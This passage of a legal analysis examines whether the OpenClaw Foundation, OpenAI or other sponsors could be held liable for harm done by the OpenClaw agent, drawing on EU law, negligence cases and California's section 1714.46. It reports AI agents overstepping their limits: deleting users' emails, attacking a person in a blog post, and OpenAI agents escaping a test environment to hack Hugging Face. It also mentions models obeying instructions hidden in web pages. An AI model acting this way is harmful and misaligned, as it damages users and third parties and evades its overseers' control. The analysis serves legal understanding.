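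OpenClaw's public code and MIT licence make it free software in the act's sense. It can also count as "intended for commercial activities", even though it began as a weekend project. The recitals say this includes cases where companies build a program into products they sell and regularly contribute to its development or finances, as Microsoft does with OpenClaw. Franzen also describes features in version 2.0 that would be of little use to a single hobbyist, such as requiring a second administrator to approve a colleague's request for wider powers.

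The viability clause is the most open to argument. OpenAI supports the computing, other companies lend maintainers, and volunteers write much of the code, so the project might survive without the foundation. But the recitals refer to "a main role" in keeping the product viable, which need not be the only one. An organisation that pays the project's core staff should meet that standard.

Steinberger's role complicates this but probably doesn't change the result. Under the Commission's guidance, as Orrick summarises it, whoever publishes a free program and has primary control over its development, releases and distribution is responsible for it. If Steinberger really is "making the calls", he could be that person. The foundation would still be a steward, because the definition depends on support, not control. Its duty to report exploited flaws depends on how far it is involved in development,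 but with six engineers on the payroll it could hardly deny being involved.

### Are American foundations covered?

Nothing in the definition requires a steward to be in Europe. The drafters did set that requirement for others, such as importers, who must be "established in the Union". Article 14 also lists where to send reports if the sender has no European base, ending with the country where most of its users live. Those rules are written for manufacturers, but Article 24 applies the duty to report exploited flaws to stewards as well. BCLP's *The Cyber Resilience Act's obligations for open source software*, another law firm's guide, gives the Linux and Apache foundations, both American, as examples of stewards.

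The duties are hard to enforce. A French or German authority could ask the OpenClaw Foundation for its security policy but couldn't fine it for refusing, and the foundation may have no European office to visit. Companies will probably exert more effective pressure. A manufacturer that sells a product in the EU has to check the free components inside it, and the recitals suggest checking whether a component gets regular security updates. The manufacturer must also report any flaw it finds to the component's maintainers and share any fix it has written. If the foundation stopped answering such reports, Microsoft would have a legal problem of its own and would raise it with the foundation.

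### What would make the foundation a manufacturer?

"Other than a manufacturer" is the one part of the definition that the foundation could fail through its own later choices. The main aid to interpreting it is guidance whose content the Commission approved on 27 July 2026. Orrick describes the guidance as adopted, while cyberresilienceact.eu's *European Commission guidance on the CRA*, an unofficial guide, says formal adoption must wait for all the translations. The guidance isn't binding either way, and only the EU's Court of Justice can settle what the act means.

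Under the recitals, a nonprofit that puts all its earnings after costs towards nonprofit aims is not engaged in commercial activity when it develops free software. Money from manufacturers doesn't change that by itself, so OpenAI's donations are not a problem on their own. But if the foundation gave donors security fixes a month before everyone else, for example, an authority could reasonably treat the donations as payment.

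Paid support is less clear. Under the recitals, charging for technical support is a possible sign of commercial activity if the price does more than recover costs. The guidance is less strict. Orrick reports that, under it, merely offering support, consultancy or training as a separate purchase doesn't put the software on the market. The foundation could therefore probably sell support contracts, provided the program worked equally well without one and the profits went back into the foundation's mission. But the guidance is non-binding, so it would be wise to get legal advice before relying on it.

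Software that people use only through a browser is generally outside the act, so a company that rents out OpenClaw on its own servers might not be supplying a covered product. But if the foundation designed an online service that the installed program needed for one of its functions, the service would count as part of the product. And if the foundation gave the program away mainly to sell subscriptions to the service, it would be monetising the software. ClawHub, where people share skills, carries less legal risk because hosting software on an open repository doesn't in itself place it on the market.

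On 29 September, Lin (2026) announced OpenClaw Enterprise, which helps organisations manage large numbers of agents that run continuously. Lin says it was built because most IT departments respond to programs like OpenClaw by banning them. It is a control plane, the layer from which administrators decide what each agent may do. It keeps different teams' agents apart on shared machines, records what they do, and lets an organisation swap in its own model, harness or sandbox. OpenAI started the work and donated it to the foundation, and Red Hat and NVIDIA have since helped to develop it. OpenAI and Red Hat are trying it out internally. Lin considered it ready for internal pilots in September, with version 1.0 due by the end of the year.

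The terms of OpenClaw Enterprise don't suggest a commercial product, although its name does. Organisations run it on their own infrastructure, and Lin promises that it "will always be free for any organization to use". Goodtech's *OpenClaw Enterprise* (2026) reports that the software carries the MIT licence. On those terms, the foundation is a steward of OpenClaw Enterprise, as it is of OpenClaw. If Red Hat packaged the software and sold it under its own brand, Red Hat would be the manufacturer of that package and the foundation would still be a steward.

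If the foundation itself offered a paid edition, it would have a manufacturer's duties for that edition but still only a steward's duties for the free one. The guidance applies this split to any legal person that offers both paid and free versions of a program, even if the code is nearly identical. The foundation would need to prove that the paid edition was secure by default, and it would be awkward to explain why the free one was not.

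The same choices would probably decide whether the foundation can rely on the Product Liability Directive's exclusion for non-commercial software. As things stand, a European whose files OpenClaw deletes most likely has no claim against the foundation under that directive. The victim would have to sue for negligence instead, because the Cyber Resilience Act doesn't provide a claim either. Under that act, a steward owes its duties to the public, and authorities enforce them.

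### Do the authors of free software owe their users a duty of care?

In common-law countries such as England and the United States, much of the law of negligence comes from earlier court decisions. No decision appears to hold the developers of a free program liable to a user for careless code, but the absence of such a decision doesn't make them immune.

A defendant can be liable in negligence even if the claimant paid nothing. In *Donoghue v Stevenson* (1932), a woman said she had found a snail in her ginger beer. A friend had bought the drink, so she had no contract with anyone, but the House of Lords held that the manufacturer could still owe her a duty of care. The type of loss usually matters more than payment. Courts readily recognise a duty not to injure people or damage their belongings, but for purely financial losses the claimant usually has to show a special relationship, such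 as the defendant having taken on responsibility for the claimant's affairs.

A claim would therefore be stronger over an OpenClaw agent that switched off a freezer and ruined somebody's medicine than over the agent that took a place on a gym's waiting list. Deleted files fall somewhere between, and the law is unsettled on whether losing data is damage to property. The MIT licence's disclaimer also makes it hard for a user to argue that the developers took on responsibility for anything.

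The law also distinguishes between doing harm and failing to prevent it, and it seldom requires people to help strangers. If a victim complains that the foundation should have written a better safety check, a judge may reply that it had no duty to write anything. But the victim could instead complain that the foundation published a program that runs dangerous commands by default, which is an act rather than a failure to act. Both complaints can describe the same software, so the outcome may depend heavily on which one the judge finds more natural.

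### Tulip Trading v van der Laan

The closest case concerned bitcoin. Tulip Trading, a company associated with the Australian computer scientist Craig Wright, said it owned about 111,000 bitcoin, worth billions of dollars. It said that hackers had broken into Wright's home computer in 2020 and that the private keys, the secret codes needed to move the coins, were gone. Tulip sued developers who it said controlled the software of four bitcoin networks. It argued that they had a duty, both in negligence and as fiduciaries, to write a patch restoring its access to the coins. A fiduciary, such as a trustee, must act loyally in someone else's interests.

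Most of the developers lived abroad, so Tulip first had to show an English court that there was a serious issue to be tried. In March 2022 the High Court held that there wasn't. The loss was purely financial, Tulip was complaining about a failure to act, and there was no limit to the number of people who might make similar demands. The judge also doubted that owners had entrusted their property to a shifting group of programmers. But she thought developers might conceivably owe some duty if they changed the software to benefit themselves at the owners' expense.

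The Court of Appeal unanimously reversed that decision in February 2023. Lord Justice Birss accepted that Tulip could win only if the law on fiduciaries developed significantly, but thought there was a realistic argument that it should. On Tulip's account, a small and identifiable group controlled the official code and decided which changes went into it, and owners could not make those changes themselves. When developers fixed a bug, they decided for everyone who held coins, and it was arguable that this power carried duties of loyalty, perhaps including a duty to act. The developers disputed that they had such control. The court said a trial should establish the facts before anyone settled the law.

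The trial never took place. In March 2024 the High Court ruled in a separate case that Wright was not Satoshi Nakamoto, the pseudonymous inventor of bitcoin, though he had long claimed to be. It later found that he had forged documents on a large scale. Tulip dropped its claim that year. The Court of Appeal's decision therefore establishes only that the argument deserved a hearing.

A claim that the OpenClaw Foundation is a fiduciary looks weak because OpenClaw's developers have less power over their users than Tulip said the bitcoin developers had. The coins existed only on a shared network, so an owner couldn't recover them by running different software alone. Someone who dislikes a change to OpenClaw can stay on the old version or edit the code, and their files remain on their own computer.

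In other respects a claimant would have an easier time. Tulip demanded that volunteers do new work for it, whereas the owner of the ruined medicine would be complaining about a program the developers had already released. The bitcoin developers could also say they were a loose and changing group with nobody in charge. The OpenClaw Foundation has a name, a staff and a declared mission to look after the code, which make it a sensible place to put duties and also a convenient defendant.

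### Could the foundation pay?

Even a victim who won in court might not collect much. OpenClaw's launch statement gives no figure for the foundation's assets or income and doesn't mention insurance. The foundation has a full-time paid team, so it is almost certainly large enough to have to file Form 990, the full annual return for US charities, which anyone can read. The form shows assets, income and the amount spent on insurance, but not how much the policies would pay out. If the foundation's accounts follow the calendar year, its return for 2026 is due in May 2027, or up to six months later with an extension.

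A rough calculation shows why the missing figures matter. The foundation reports 4.5 million new claws a week, though it isn't clear what a claw is. If a faulty release harmed one in 10,000 of a single week's new claws, and each case cost $5,000, the total would be $2.25 million. The rate and the cost per case are invented, but that total would be serious for an organisation that named ten staff at its launch. If the foundation went bankrupt, the people who repair the code would lose their jobs, which would harm everyone else who runs OpenClaw.

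American courts once gave charities broad immunity from negligence claims, so that donations wouldn't go to claimants. Most states have since abandoned that immunity, although some still limit liability. Massachusetts, for example, generally caps a charity's liability for harm done in its charitable work at $20,000. A 1997 federal law protects unpaid volunteers at nonprofits from most claims for ordinary carelessness, but doesn't protect the organisation itself. The second view recommends roughly the same division, which helps victims only if the organisation has money.

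Supporters of this view answer that the foundation can buy insurance, as hospitals and other charities do. Insurance would also bring scrutiny, since an insurer would want to know about the default settings before quoting a price. But OpenClaw is hard to insure. One bad release could harm thousands of people on the same day, whereas car accidents mostly happen one at a time, so premiums from careful drivers cover the others. Since January 2026, American insurers have also been able to use standard wording to exclude generative AI from general liability policies, so a foundation could hold an ordinary policy that didn't cover its main risk.

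OpenAI, Red Hat and the other sponsors could fill the gap by paying for specialist insurance or setting aside money for claims, at a small cost for companies of that size. This would also address the complaint that businesses profit from free code while strangers bear the risk. But nothing on the public record shows that any sponsor has agreed to do this, and donating to a charity doesn't normally make the donor liable for its debts. A victim with a good claim against a foundation with no money would have to rely on the sponsors' generosity or find legal grounds to sue them directly.

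## Third view: the lab is responsible for what it funds and directs

People who hold the third view think victims should be able to sue OpenAI directly. The company employs Peter Steinberger, who still leads OpenClaw, and gives the project money, computing power and staff time. It also gains from OpenClaw's success, because it sells language models and an agent that works through the night uses them far more than a person typing questions does. Its staff can see how the public uses a popular agent while they build OpenAI's own.

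If OpenAI had bought OpenClaw, few people would doubt that it was responsible for the design. Instead, a charity holds the code while an OpenAI employee makes many of the decisions about it. Supporters of this view argue that a victim shouldn't lose their claim because of that legal arrangement. They add that OpenAI can afford both precautions and compensation, and knows more about how models misbehave than a charity with six engineers does. The threat of a large award would also deter OpenAI more than it would a foundation with few assets, which could be as unable to pay as a poor operator.

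The more defensible version of this view holds OpenAI responsible to the extent that its people direct the work, rather than for its funding alone. The University of Michigan has given the OpenClaw Foundation more money than OpenAI has, but hardly anyone would blame the university if OpenClaw deleted someone's inbox.

### Would liability end sponsorship?

Critics of this view usually reply that companies would stop helping. Steinberger wrote on X that "OpenAI hired me, not OpenClaw", and that the foundation has sponsors rather than owners. A sponsor that might have to pay for every accident can easily avoid the risk by leaving.

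Some invented figures show why this could be a loss. Suppose OpenAI's support is worth $2 million a year to OpenAI and $20 million to everyone else who uses the software, and leads to $5 million of harm. The support does much more good than harm, but if OpenAI had to pay for all the harm, it would lose $3 million a year and would probably end its support, because most of the benefit goes to other people.

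The result changes if OpenAI is liable only for harm that reasonable care would have prevented. Suppose a $500,000 security review would prevent $4 million of the harm. A sponsor that paid for the review would owe nothing for the remaining $1 million and would still be $1.5 million better off than if it had withdrawn. Most of the legal routes below require somebody to have been careless or worse, so liability threatens sponsorship less than it first appears to.

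A more awkward objection is that liability for direction would fall hardest on the most useful sponsors. A company that lends engineers to fix security flaws is involved in the decisions and could be blamed for them, while one that only gives money directs nothing. Microsoft, Red Hat and Tencent all have staff working on OpenClaw, so a rule broad enough to cover OpenAI might cover them too, and their lawyers could well advise them to give only money instead.

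That objection is weakest when the complaint is about an employee's own careless work. Companies are already responsible for their employees' mistakes in almost everything else they do, and they still hire people.

### Steinberger as OpenAI's employee

An employer is liable for wrongs that its staff commit in the course of their jobs, even if the employer was not careless. A victim would have to prove that Steinberger was OpenAI's employee, that he personally committed a tort, and that he did so within the scope of his employment. His employment is public knowledge, so the dispute would be about the other two points.

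Courts in California, where OpenAI is based, read scope of employment broadly, to include work the employer asked for, things that naturally go with the job, and risks the job makes foreseeable. In February Steinberger wrote on his website, steipete, that OpenAI had made "strong commitments to enable me to dedicate my time" to OpenClaw, which makes it hard to describe the project as a hobby. But he also described his next mission as an agent "that even my mum can use", and OpenAI could say it hired him for that. His employment contract and a record of his hours might settle the question, and a claimant could ask for both once a lawsuit was under way.

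OpenAI might also argue that it had in effect lent Steinberger to the foundation. When one organisation lends a worker to another, courts look at which of them had the right to control the work that went wrong. In California, both can be liable if they shared that control. The argument would therefore depend heavily on the evidence about who controls OpenClaw in practice, which the next section examines.

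The main obstacle is proving that Steinberger himself committed a tort. Hundreds of people write OpenClaw's code, and leading a project doesn't make someone liable for every mistake in it. A victim would need to connect the harm to something he did, such as approving a faulty change or deciding to leave the sandbox off by default. The victim would also have to persuade a court that a developer of free software owes strangers a duty of care, which is as uncertain for him as for the foundation.

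If the foundation doesn't pay Steinberger, he might invoke the 1997 federal law that protects nonprofit volunteers from ordinary negligence claims. But the law is for people who work without compensation, and a claimant would reply that OpenAI compensates him. If he answered that his salary was for other work, he would be supporting OpenAI's argument that OpenClaw is outside his job.

### Safety work done for somebody else

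OpenAI could also be liable for its own carelessness if it took on a safety task and did it badly. The rule comes from section 324A of the Restatement (Second) of Torts, a summary of American case law by the judges, professors and practising lawyers of the American Law Institute. Restatements aren't binding, but many courts adopt them.

Under section 324A, the defendant must have undertaken a service for another party, paid or unpaid, that it should have recognised as necessary to protect third persons or their belongings. Its failure to take reasonable care must have caused physical harm. The victim must also prove either that the carelessness increased the risk, that the defendant had taken over a duty the other party owed to the victim, or that the harm resulted from somebody's reliance on the service.

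A claimant could start from OpenClaw's launch statement, which says OpenAI "shipped Codex Security to harden the platform". Codex Security is OpenAI's tool for finding flaws in code. The claimant would need to prove what OpenAI took on. If it handed over the tool and left the maintainers to run it, it may have undertaken very little. If its staff agreed to scan each release and report what they found, OpenAI took on a task that they could perform carelessly.

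Even then, missing a flaw usually leaves a risk unchanged rather than increasing it. Reliance looks like a stronger basis for holding OpenAI responsible. If the foundation decided not to hire a security reviewer because OpenAI was checking the code, users could be worse off than if OpenAI had never offered to check it.

Two 1998 rulings show how uncertain this route is. Dow Chemical owned half of Dow Corning, which made silicone breast implants, and had tested silicones for it. Women who said the implants had made them ill sued Dow Chemical for doing that testing badly. In *Artiglio v. Corning*, the California Supreme Court ruled for Dow Chemical because its general research was too remote from the implants. In *Dow Chemical v. Mahlum*, the Nevada Supreme Court upheld an award against Dow Chemical on the same theory. Scanning OpenClaw's code would involve the finished product much more directly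 than Dow Chemical's general research on silicones did.

The physical harm requirement is the largest obstacle. Physical harm includes property damage, so the ruined medicine in the freezer would qualify, but a lost place on a gym's waiting list would not. Courts might disagree about deleted files.

### OpenAI as the supplier of a component

If a car crashes because of a faulty brake, the brake maker can be liable along with the carmaker. The best-known attempt to apply this idea to an AI company is *Garcia v. Character Technologies* (2025), in the US District Court for the Middle District of Florida. It is also the closest American case to OpenClaw so far, because a large AI company had hired a smaller project's founders and paid for its technology.

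Noam Shazeer and Daniel De Freitas worked on LaMDA, an early language model, at Google. In 2021 they wanted to release it to the public, but Google refused, citing its safety and fairness policies. They left that November and founded Character Technologies, whose app lets people chat with invented characters. In May 2023 the company arranged to use Google's cloud computing, and Google received a note that could convert into shares. In August 2024 Google agreed to a $2.7 billion deal for a non-exclusive licence to the company's model and rehired both founders.

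Sewell Setzer III, a 14-year-old in Florida, began using the app in April 2023 and became deeply attached to one of its characters. He killed himself in February 2024, moments after exchanging messages with it. His mother, Megan Garcia, sued the company, its founders and Google. The defendants asked Judge Anne Conway to dismiss the case. At that stage a court takes the claimant's allegations as true and decides only whether they would amount to a valid claim.

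On 21 May 2025 Conway let most of the case continue, including the claims against Google. Under the rule she applied, a component supplier is liable if the component itself was defective and caused the harm. The supplier is also liable if it substantially participated in building the component into the product, and the integration made the product defective and caused the harm.

Google said it had supplied no part of the app. Conway agreed that Google would not be a supplier if Character Technologies had merely used technology similar to LaMDA that Google had made public. But Garcia also alleged that Google had contributed intellectual property and AI technology to the app's design, and that the app could not have existed without Google's processors. Conway held that this, if true, was enough to count as substantial participation.

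Under this distinction, OpenAI shouldn't become a component supplier just because OpenClaw's programmers borrow something it has published for everyone. But OpenAI has supplied other things directly. A user who runs OpenClaw on GPT-5 has an OpenAI component at the centre of the agent. OpenAI also wrote the first version of OpenClaw Enterprise, the control software for companies, before donating it.

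A claimant would have to prove that one of these parts was defective, or that OpenAI's people had helped integrate it into the agent in a way that made the agent defective. A model that follows instructions hidden in a web page might be a defective part. But a general-purpose model can be reasonably safe in a chat window and dangerous in a harness that runs commands without asking, and courts usually hold whoever combined the parts responsible for that danger. With most companies' products, the model's supplier would therefore not be liable. But Steinberger works for OpenAI and leads the development of the harness, so a claimant could argue that OpenAI helped combine the parts too.

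Product liability applies to businesses that supply products, and it might cover OpenAI even if OpenAI argues that it only donates free code. Under the Restatement (Third) of Torts, a company also counts as a distributor if it provides a product to promote some other commercial activity, and free software that encourages people to buy access to models could fit. It is less clear whether software is a product at all under US law. According to Winston & Strawn (2025), a law firm, the judge in *Garcia* reasoned that the harmful conversations were possible only because of alleged defects in the app's design.

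None of this helps when the operator has chosen a rival's model, as in the Australian gym case, and the fault lies in that model.

### Knowingly helping somebody else do wrong

Garcia also accused Google of aiding and abetting. The claimant has to show that somebody else committed a wrong, and that the defendant actually knew about it and gave substantial help. It isn't enough that the defendant should have known or ignored warning signs. Routine services offered to everyone don't count as substantial help. In *Twitter v. Taamneh* (2023), the US Supreme Court rejected a claim that Twitter had aided the terrorist group Islamic State by letting its supporters use the site like anybody else.

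Conway thought Garcia had alleged enough. Google's own researchers had written about the dangers of its models, which could support an inference that Google knew Character Technologies was distributing a defective product. Unlike Twitter's accounts, Google's cloud services went only to sophisticated customers, and Google had adapted them to Character Technologies' needs.

The inference about knowledge is open to criticism. Law professor Eric Goldman points out in *Addiction Lawsuit Against Character AI Can Proceed* that the judge could not yet consider what Google or Character Technologies had done since 2021 to address those dangers. Google might have believed the problem was solved, and evidence of that could have changed the result later.

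For OpenClaw, the main obstacle would be proving knowledge. OpenAI must know about the risky default settings, since the project documents them. But knowing that a program is risky isn't the same as knowing that someone is committing a wrong by releasing it, and no court appears to have held that releasing OpenClaw is wrongful. A claimant would have a better case over a specific flaw. If OpenAI's staff read a researcher's private report of one and then helped the project promote the faulty version for another two months, that would be much closer to actual knowledge.

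OpenAI sells access to its models to everyone, but donating computing to one project and assigning a team to improve it is closer to the tailored help that Garcia described.

### How *Garcia* ended, and how far it applies

Google strongly disagreed with the ruling. Its spokesperson told Law360 (*Google, Character.AI Can't Escape Suit Over Teen's Suicide*) that the two companies were "entirely separate" and that Google had not designed or managed any part of the app. No jury decided whether that was true. In January 2026, Google and Character Technologies agreed to settle Garcia's case and several other families' suits on undisclosed terms. The ruling therefore shows only what one trial judge would have let Garcia try to prove. It doesn't bind other courts or establish that Google did anything wrong.

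The claims against Google in *Garcia* survived because Garcia alleged that, before Sewell's death, Google's engineers had built the underlying model and its cloud business had supplied the processors. The claims didn't survive because Google hired the founders and licensed their technology, since it did so about five months after he died and that can't have caused his death.

A claim against OpenAI as a supplier would be weaker than Garcia's. Steinberger wrote OpenClaw before he joined OpenAI, and no one appears to allege that OpenAI invented it. OpenClaw's users can choose among several companies' models, whereas Character Technologies allegedly depended on Google's technology. The OpenClaw Foundation is also a charity that gives its software away, while Character Technologies sold subscriptions at $9.99 a month.

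A claim against OpenAI as an employer would be stronger. Shazeer and De Freitas didn't work for Google while Sewell was using their app, but Steinberger has worked for OpenAI throughout the foundation's existence and has continued to lead OpenClaw.

### Partnership, and what incorporation changes

In a general partnership, each partner can be liable for all of the partnership's debts. Under California law, two or more persons who carry on a business for profit as co-owners form a partnership, whether or not they intend to.

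This rule surprised several investors in *Samuels v. Lido DAO* (2024), a decision of the US District Court for the Northern District of California. Lido lets people earn a return on cryptocurrency. It is a decentralised autonomous organisation (DAO), which means that it has no ordinary company behind it and that holders of its tokens vote on what it does. Andrew Samuels bought Lido's tokens on an exchange and lost money. He sued Lido and four venture capital firms that had invested in it, arguing that the tokens were unregistered securities.

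Judge Vince Chhabria had to decide whether Lido could be sued as a general partnership and whether the four firms were members of it, according to the law firm Davis Wright Tremaine (2025). He found that Samuels had plausibly alleged a partnership. He let the case continue against Paradigm, Andreessen Horowitz and Dragonfly but dismissed the claims against Robot Ventures, distinguishing the firms by their alleged participation. According to Winston & Strawn's *DAOs Watch Out* (2024), the ruling relied chiefly on the argument that investors had "meaningfully participated" in governance. As in *Garcia*, the judge assumed the allegations were true and did not rule on whether they were.

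Critics thought the test was far too loose. One, quoted by DL News, said that even posting in a forum might make someone liable.

*Lido* is unlikely to help a claimant against OpenAI, although the third view also bases responsibility on participation. The OpenClaw Foundation is a corporation and a charity. Under California's partnership law, as in most states, an organisation formed under a different statute, such as the one for nonprofit corporations, isn't a partnership. The foundation's donors don't own it and can't share its profits. A claimant would have to identify a separate business that OpenAI and the foundation ran together for profit, and nothing on the public record suggests there was one.

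Harm from before the foundation existed is a slightly different matter. OpenClaw had no corporation around it in February, when Summer Yue lost her emails and the agent attacked Scott Shambaugh. It would be hard to call the project a partnership, because giving software away is an unusual way to run a business for profit and the co-owners would be hard to identify.

Incorporation matters in a second way, because a corporation's debts are its own. If a victim wins $2 million from the foundation and it has only $200,000, the victim can't collect the rest from OpenAI just because OpenAI is a donor. Courts make exceptions, which lawyers call piercing the corporate veil, but the tests are strict. The US District Court for the Middle District of Florida set out Florida's test in *Garcia*. The people behind a company must have dominated it so completely that it had no independent existence. They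 must also have used it fraudulently or for an improper purpose, and this misuse must have caused the injury.

Garcia alleged that Shazeer and De Freitas had set up their company to get around Google's safety rules and protect its brand. Conway thought her allegations could conceivably support such a theory against the founders, and gave her 90 days to look for evidence on whether the court had jurisdiction over them. Someone suing over OpenClaw might similarly claim that OpenAI kept the project outside the company to avoid its own safety rules, though there is no public evidence that this was its reason. The foundation has several donors and its own staff and stated purpose, which count against treating it as a front. Courts in some states also consider whether an organisation had enough money to cover its risks, so a foundation with no insurance would be easier to challenge.

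Incorporating the foundation protects OpenAI from the foundation's debts, but it doesn't protect anyone from the consequences of their own conduct. If Steinberger is personally careless, or OpenAI botches a safety check, the foundation's separate existence is no defence. The nonprofit therefore protects OpenAI less than supporters of the third view tend to fear.

### The Uniswap ruling

Defenders of sponsors have their own recent precedent in a case about Uniswap, a set of programs through which people trade cryptocurrency directly with one another. Some buyers lost money on scam tokens that strangers had created, and sued the company that developed the programs, its investors and others. The defendants included the Uniswap Foundation, which its law firm, Morrison Cohen, describes as a nonprofit formed to support the system's growth.

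A federal judge in New York dismissed the case in 2023. In *Nessa Risley v. Universal Navigation Inc* (2025), the US Court of Appeals for the Second Circuit agreed with her on the federal securities claims. The judges thought it "defies logic" to hold the drafter of computer code liable under securities law for a stranger's misuse of the platform. Their ruling was a summary order, which doesn't set a precedent. They sent the state-law claims back to the trial court, which rejected them on 2 March 2026, according to the National Law Review. The claimants hadn't plausibly alleged that the defendants actually knew of the frauds, deceived consumers or enriched themselves unjustly, as The Block reported in *Uniswap wins full dismissal in long-running scam token class action*. Brian Nistler, a lawyer at Uniswap's developer, welcomed the decision as another refusal to make developers liable for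 other people's misuse of open-source code.

The ruling would help OpenAI most in a case about a malicious skill. A stranger writes the skill, as strangers created the scam tokens, and the harness works as its developers designed it to. A sponsor probably wouldn't be liable for a malicious skill just because it knew in general that some skills are malicious.

*Risley* would help much less if OpenClaw itself was at fault. The Uniswap buyers complained about fraudulent tokens rather than a bug in the exchange, whereas a person whose files disappear because OpenClaw lost an instruction is complaining about the program. The case also concerned securities and consumer law, so it doesn't settle whether developers must take reasonable care to avoid damaging property.

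The facts help reconcile *Lido* and *Risley*, which appear to conflict. In *Lido*, Samuels sued over tokens that Lido itself had issued, and the investors he named had allegedly helped run it. In *Risley*, the Uniswap buyers sought to recover losses that third parties had caused.

### California's ban on blaming the AI

Under section 1714.46 of California's Civil Code, a defendant who "developed, modified, or used" artificial intelligence that allegedly caused harm may not argue that the AI "autonomously caused the harm". The section took effect on 1 January 2026, and it rules out the defense that nobody told the agent to do what it did.

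The rule began as a bill, AB 316. The California Senate Judiciary Committee's *AB 316 (Krell)* (2025) found no example of a defendant winning with this argument, but mentioned one that had tried. Air Canada's chatbot wrongly told a passenger that he could claim a bereavement discount after his flight. The airline argued that the chatbot was a separate legal entity responsible for its own actions. A Canadian tribunal disagreed and ordered the airline to pay him $812.02.

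Opponents worried that the bill would stop companies from presenting any evidence about how an AI behaved. The final text, reproduced in FindLaw's *California Code, Civil Code*, lets defendants present evidence about causation, whether the harm was foreseeable, and other people's share of the fault. It removes one defense but doesn't create a new right to sue, so a victim still has to prove every part of an ordinary claim.

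Whether a sponsor "developed, modified, or used" the AI depends on what it did. If the agent ran on an OpenAI model, OpenAI plainly developed the AI. If it ran on Claude, a claimant would have to rely on OpenAI's work on the harness. Public.Law's *Civil Code section 1714.46* defines artificial intelligence as a system that can "infer from the input it receives how to generate outputs" that influence physical or virtual environments. OpenAI could argue that the model does the inferring and the harness only carries out commands. A claimant could reply that the two are one system, since the model can't delete a file until the harness acts. The claimant's reading seems more natural, but no court appears to have considered it.

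On that reading, both OpenAI and its employee have modified the AI when the employee changes OpenClaw's code as part of the job, but a company that only gives money hasn't modified it. An early draft, which LegiPlex reproduces, covered a defendant who "developed or used" AI. Legislators later added "modified" but never added funding. OpenAI is also trying out OpenClaw Enterprise internally, but using one copy of a program wouldn't normally make OpenAI a user of somebody else's copy.

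The section would probably make little difference to a case against OpenAI as a sponsor, because its lawyers would not need to blame the agent. They would argue that the foundation published the software, the operator chose the settings, and OpenAI owed the victim nothing. The section allows all of those arguments. It matters more for operators. The owner of the agent that insulted Shambaugh, for example, could not argue in a Californian court that the agent had acted on its own.

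### The Hugging Face suits

OpenAI already faces lawsuits over AI agents, but they concern agents it ran itself. In July 2026, a large group of its agents escaped a test environment and broke into Hugging Face, a site where people share AI models. Legal Advocates for Safe Science and Technology (LASST), a nonprofit, sued OpenAI on 29 September, accusing it of breaking California's computer crime law and its Unfair Competition Law, according to Lotz (2026), in *OpenAI hit with landmark lawsuit following Hugging Face hack*.

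LASST wants a court order to prevent another hack and isn't asking for damages, as Constantin (2026) reports in *OpenAI lawsuit asks court to stop its AI agents hacking again*. Hugging Face is not a party to the suit. LASST says it can sue because it had to divert staff and money to deal with the hack. OpenAI calls the suit "completely without merit".

LASST relies on section 1714.46, but its reasoning would be harder to apply to OpenClaw. Bot Mutiny's *Nonprofit Sues OpenAI Over Agents' Hugging Face Breach* (2026) quotes LASST's argument that OpenAI "is both the developer and deployer" of the AI. OpenAI trained the models, started the agents and ran them on its own systems, so there was no separate operator to share the blame. When OpenClaw causes harm, someone else has usually deployed it by installing it, giving it access to accounts and telling it what to do, even if OpenAI developed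 the model.

California's suit, filed on 16 November, also concerns OpenAI's own systems. The California Attorney General's *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief* alleges that OpenAI deliberately removed safeguards from experimental models and missed signs that agents had escaped. It calls the attack "entirely foreseeable". It also claims public nuisance, which covers conduct that harms the community at large. OpenAI's spokesperson replied that the state was singling the company out over a problem every major lab has identified, EconoTimes reported. Four other nonprofits sued OpenAI and several rivals over the companies' own systems on 12 November and asked a judge to freeze work on the most advanced models, according to Bot Mutiny's *Nonprofits Sue OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta to Freeze Frontier AI* (2026).

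These cases could still affect OpenClaw. If a court finds that OpenAI should have foreseen that its agents would break into other people's computers, a later claimant could use the same evidence to show what OpenAI knew about agents in general. That would help prove that a harm was foreseeable, but not that OpenAI was responsible for an agent on a stranger's laptop.

News and web searches in early December 2026 found no lawsuit over OpenClaw that names OpenAI. The searches did not cover court records, so they could have missed a small or recent case. Lawyers are willing to sue the company. *Another Week of Lawsuits Piling Up at OpenAI* (Bernard and Hendrix, 2026) counted eight new suits by state attorneys general and five by private claimants in a single week of October. One likely reason nobody has sued over OpenClaw is that the best-known incidents involved small losses, such as deleted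 emails, an insulting blog post and a place on a waiting list, and few people would pay a lawyer to test five uncertain theories over them.

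## Who controls OpenClaw in practice

The third view depends heavily on who directs OpenClaw in practice. If OpenAI directs it through its staff, a victim has a decent argument for suing OpenAI. If the OpenClaw Foundation directs it and OpenAI only helps, the victim will probably have to seek compensation from someone else.

People who consider the project independent cite Steinberger's statement that OpenAI hired him and not OpenClaw. They add that the foundation is a charity with its own staff and several donors, and that OpenClaw runs on rival labs' models. People who doubt its independence reply that Steinberger leads a team at OpenAI called Claw Labs and still "keeps making the calls" at OpenClaw, while OpenAI supplies money and free computing.

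All of this can be true at once, because control covers several powers. A trademark owner can stop others from using the name. Whoever holds release rights decides which code reaches users. An employer can give its staff instructions, and a donor can stop donating.

### The code and the name

By late August, the introductory page of OpenClaw's code repository described the foundation as the developer and had the notice "MIT © OpenClaw Foundation". This notice is weak evidence that the foundation owns the code. More than 2,700 people had contributed code by August, according to AI Engineer's *OpenClaw* (2026), a conference organiser's profile of the project. US law normally requires a signed document to transfer copyright, and nothing public shows that the contributors signed their rights over. But uncertainty about ownership makes little difference to control, since the MIT licence lets anybody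 copy the code and develop it separately.

A group that disliked OpenAI's influence could publish its own version of OpenClaw, but would generally need the trademark owner's permission to use the name. The UK Intellectual Property Office's *Trade Mark Journal No.2026/010 6 March 2026* (2026) shows that a company called Amantus Machina GmbH applied for the OPENCLAW mark on 13 February, the day before Steinberger announced his move to OpenAI. The journal also lists the company's application for CLAWHUB, the name of the project's skill exchange.

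Both applications claim priority from Austrian filings of 29 January, a day before the project took the name OpenClaw. Whoever filed them must have known the name in advance, which suggests a company close to Steinberger, who is Austrian, but the journal doesn't list the company's owners. The company may since have transferred the marks to the foundation, as founders often do, and the UK register would show the transfer. If it hasn't, the marks' owner could in principle stop the foundation from using the project's name in the UK.

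Some of the project's services also have no clear legal operator. OpenClaw (2026) published terms for its Discord chat bots that took effect on 20 August, after the foundation's launch. The terms name "the OpenClaw project" and its maintainers as the operator and don't mention the foundation. A project isn't a legal person, so a user with a complaint about stored messages would struggle to work out whom to sue.

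### Who can release a new version

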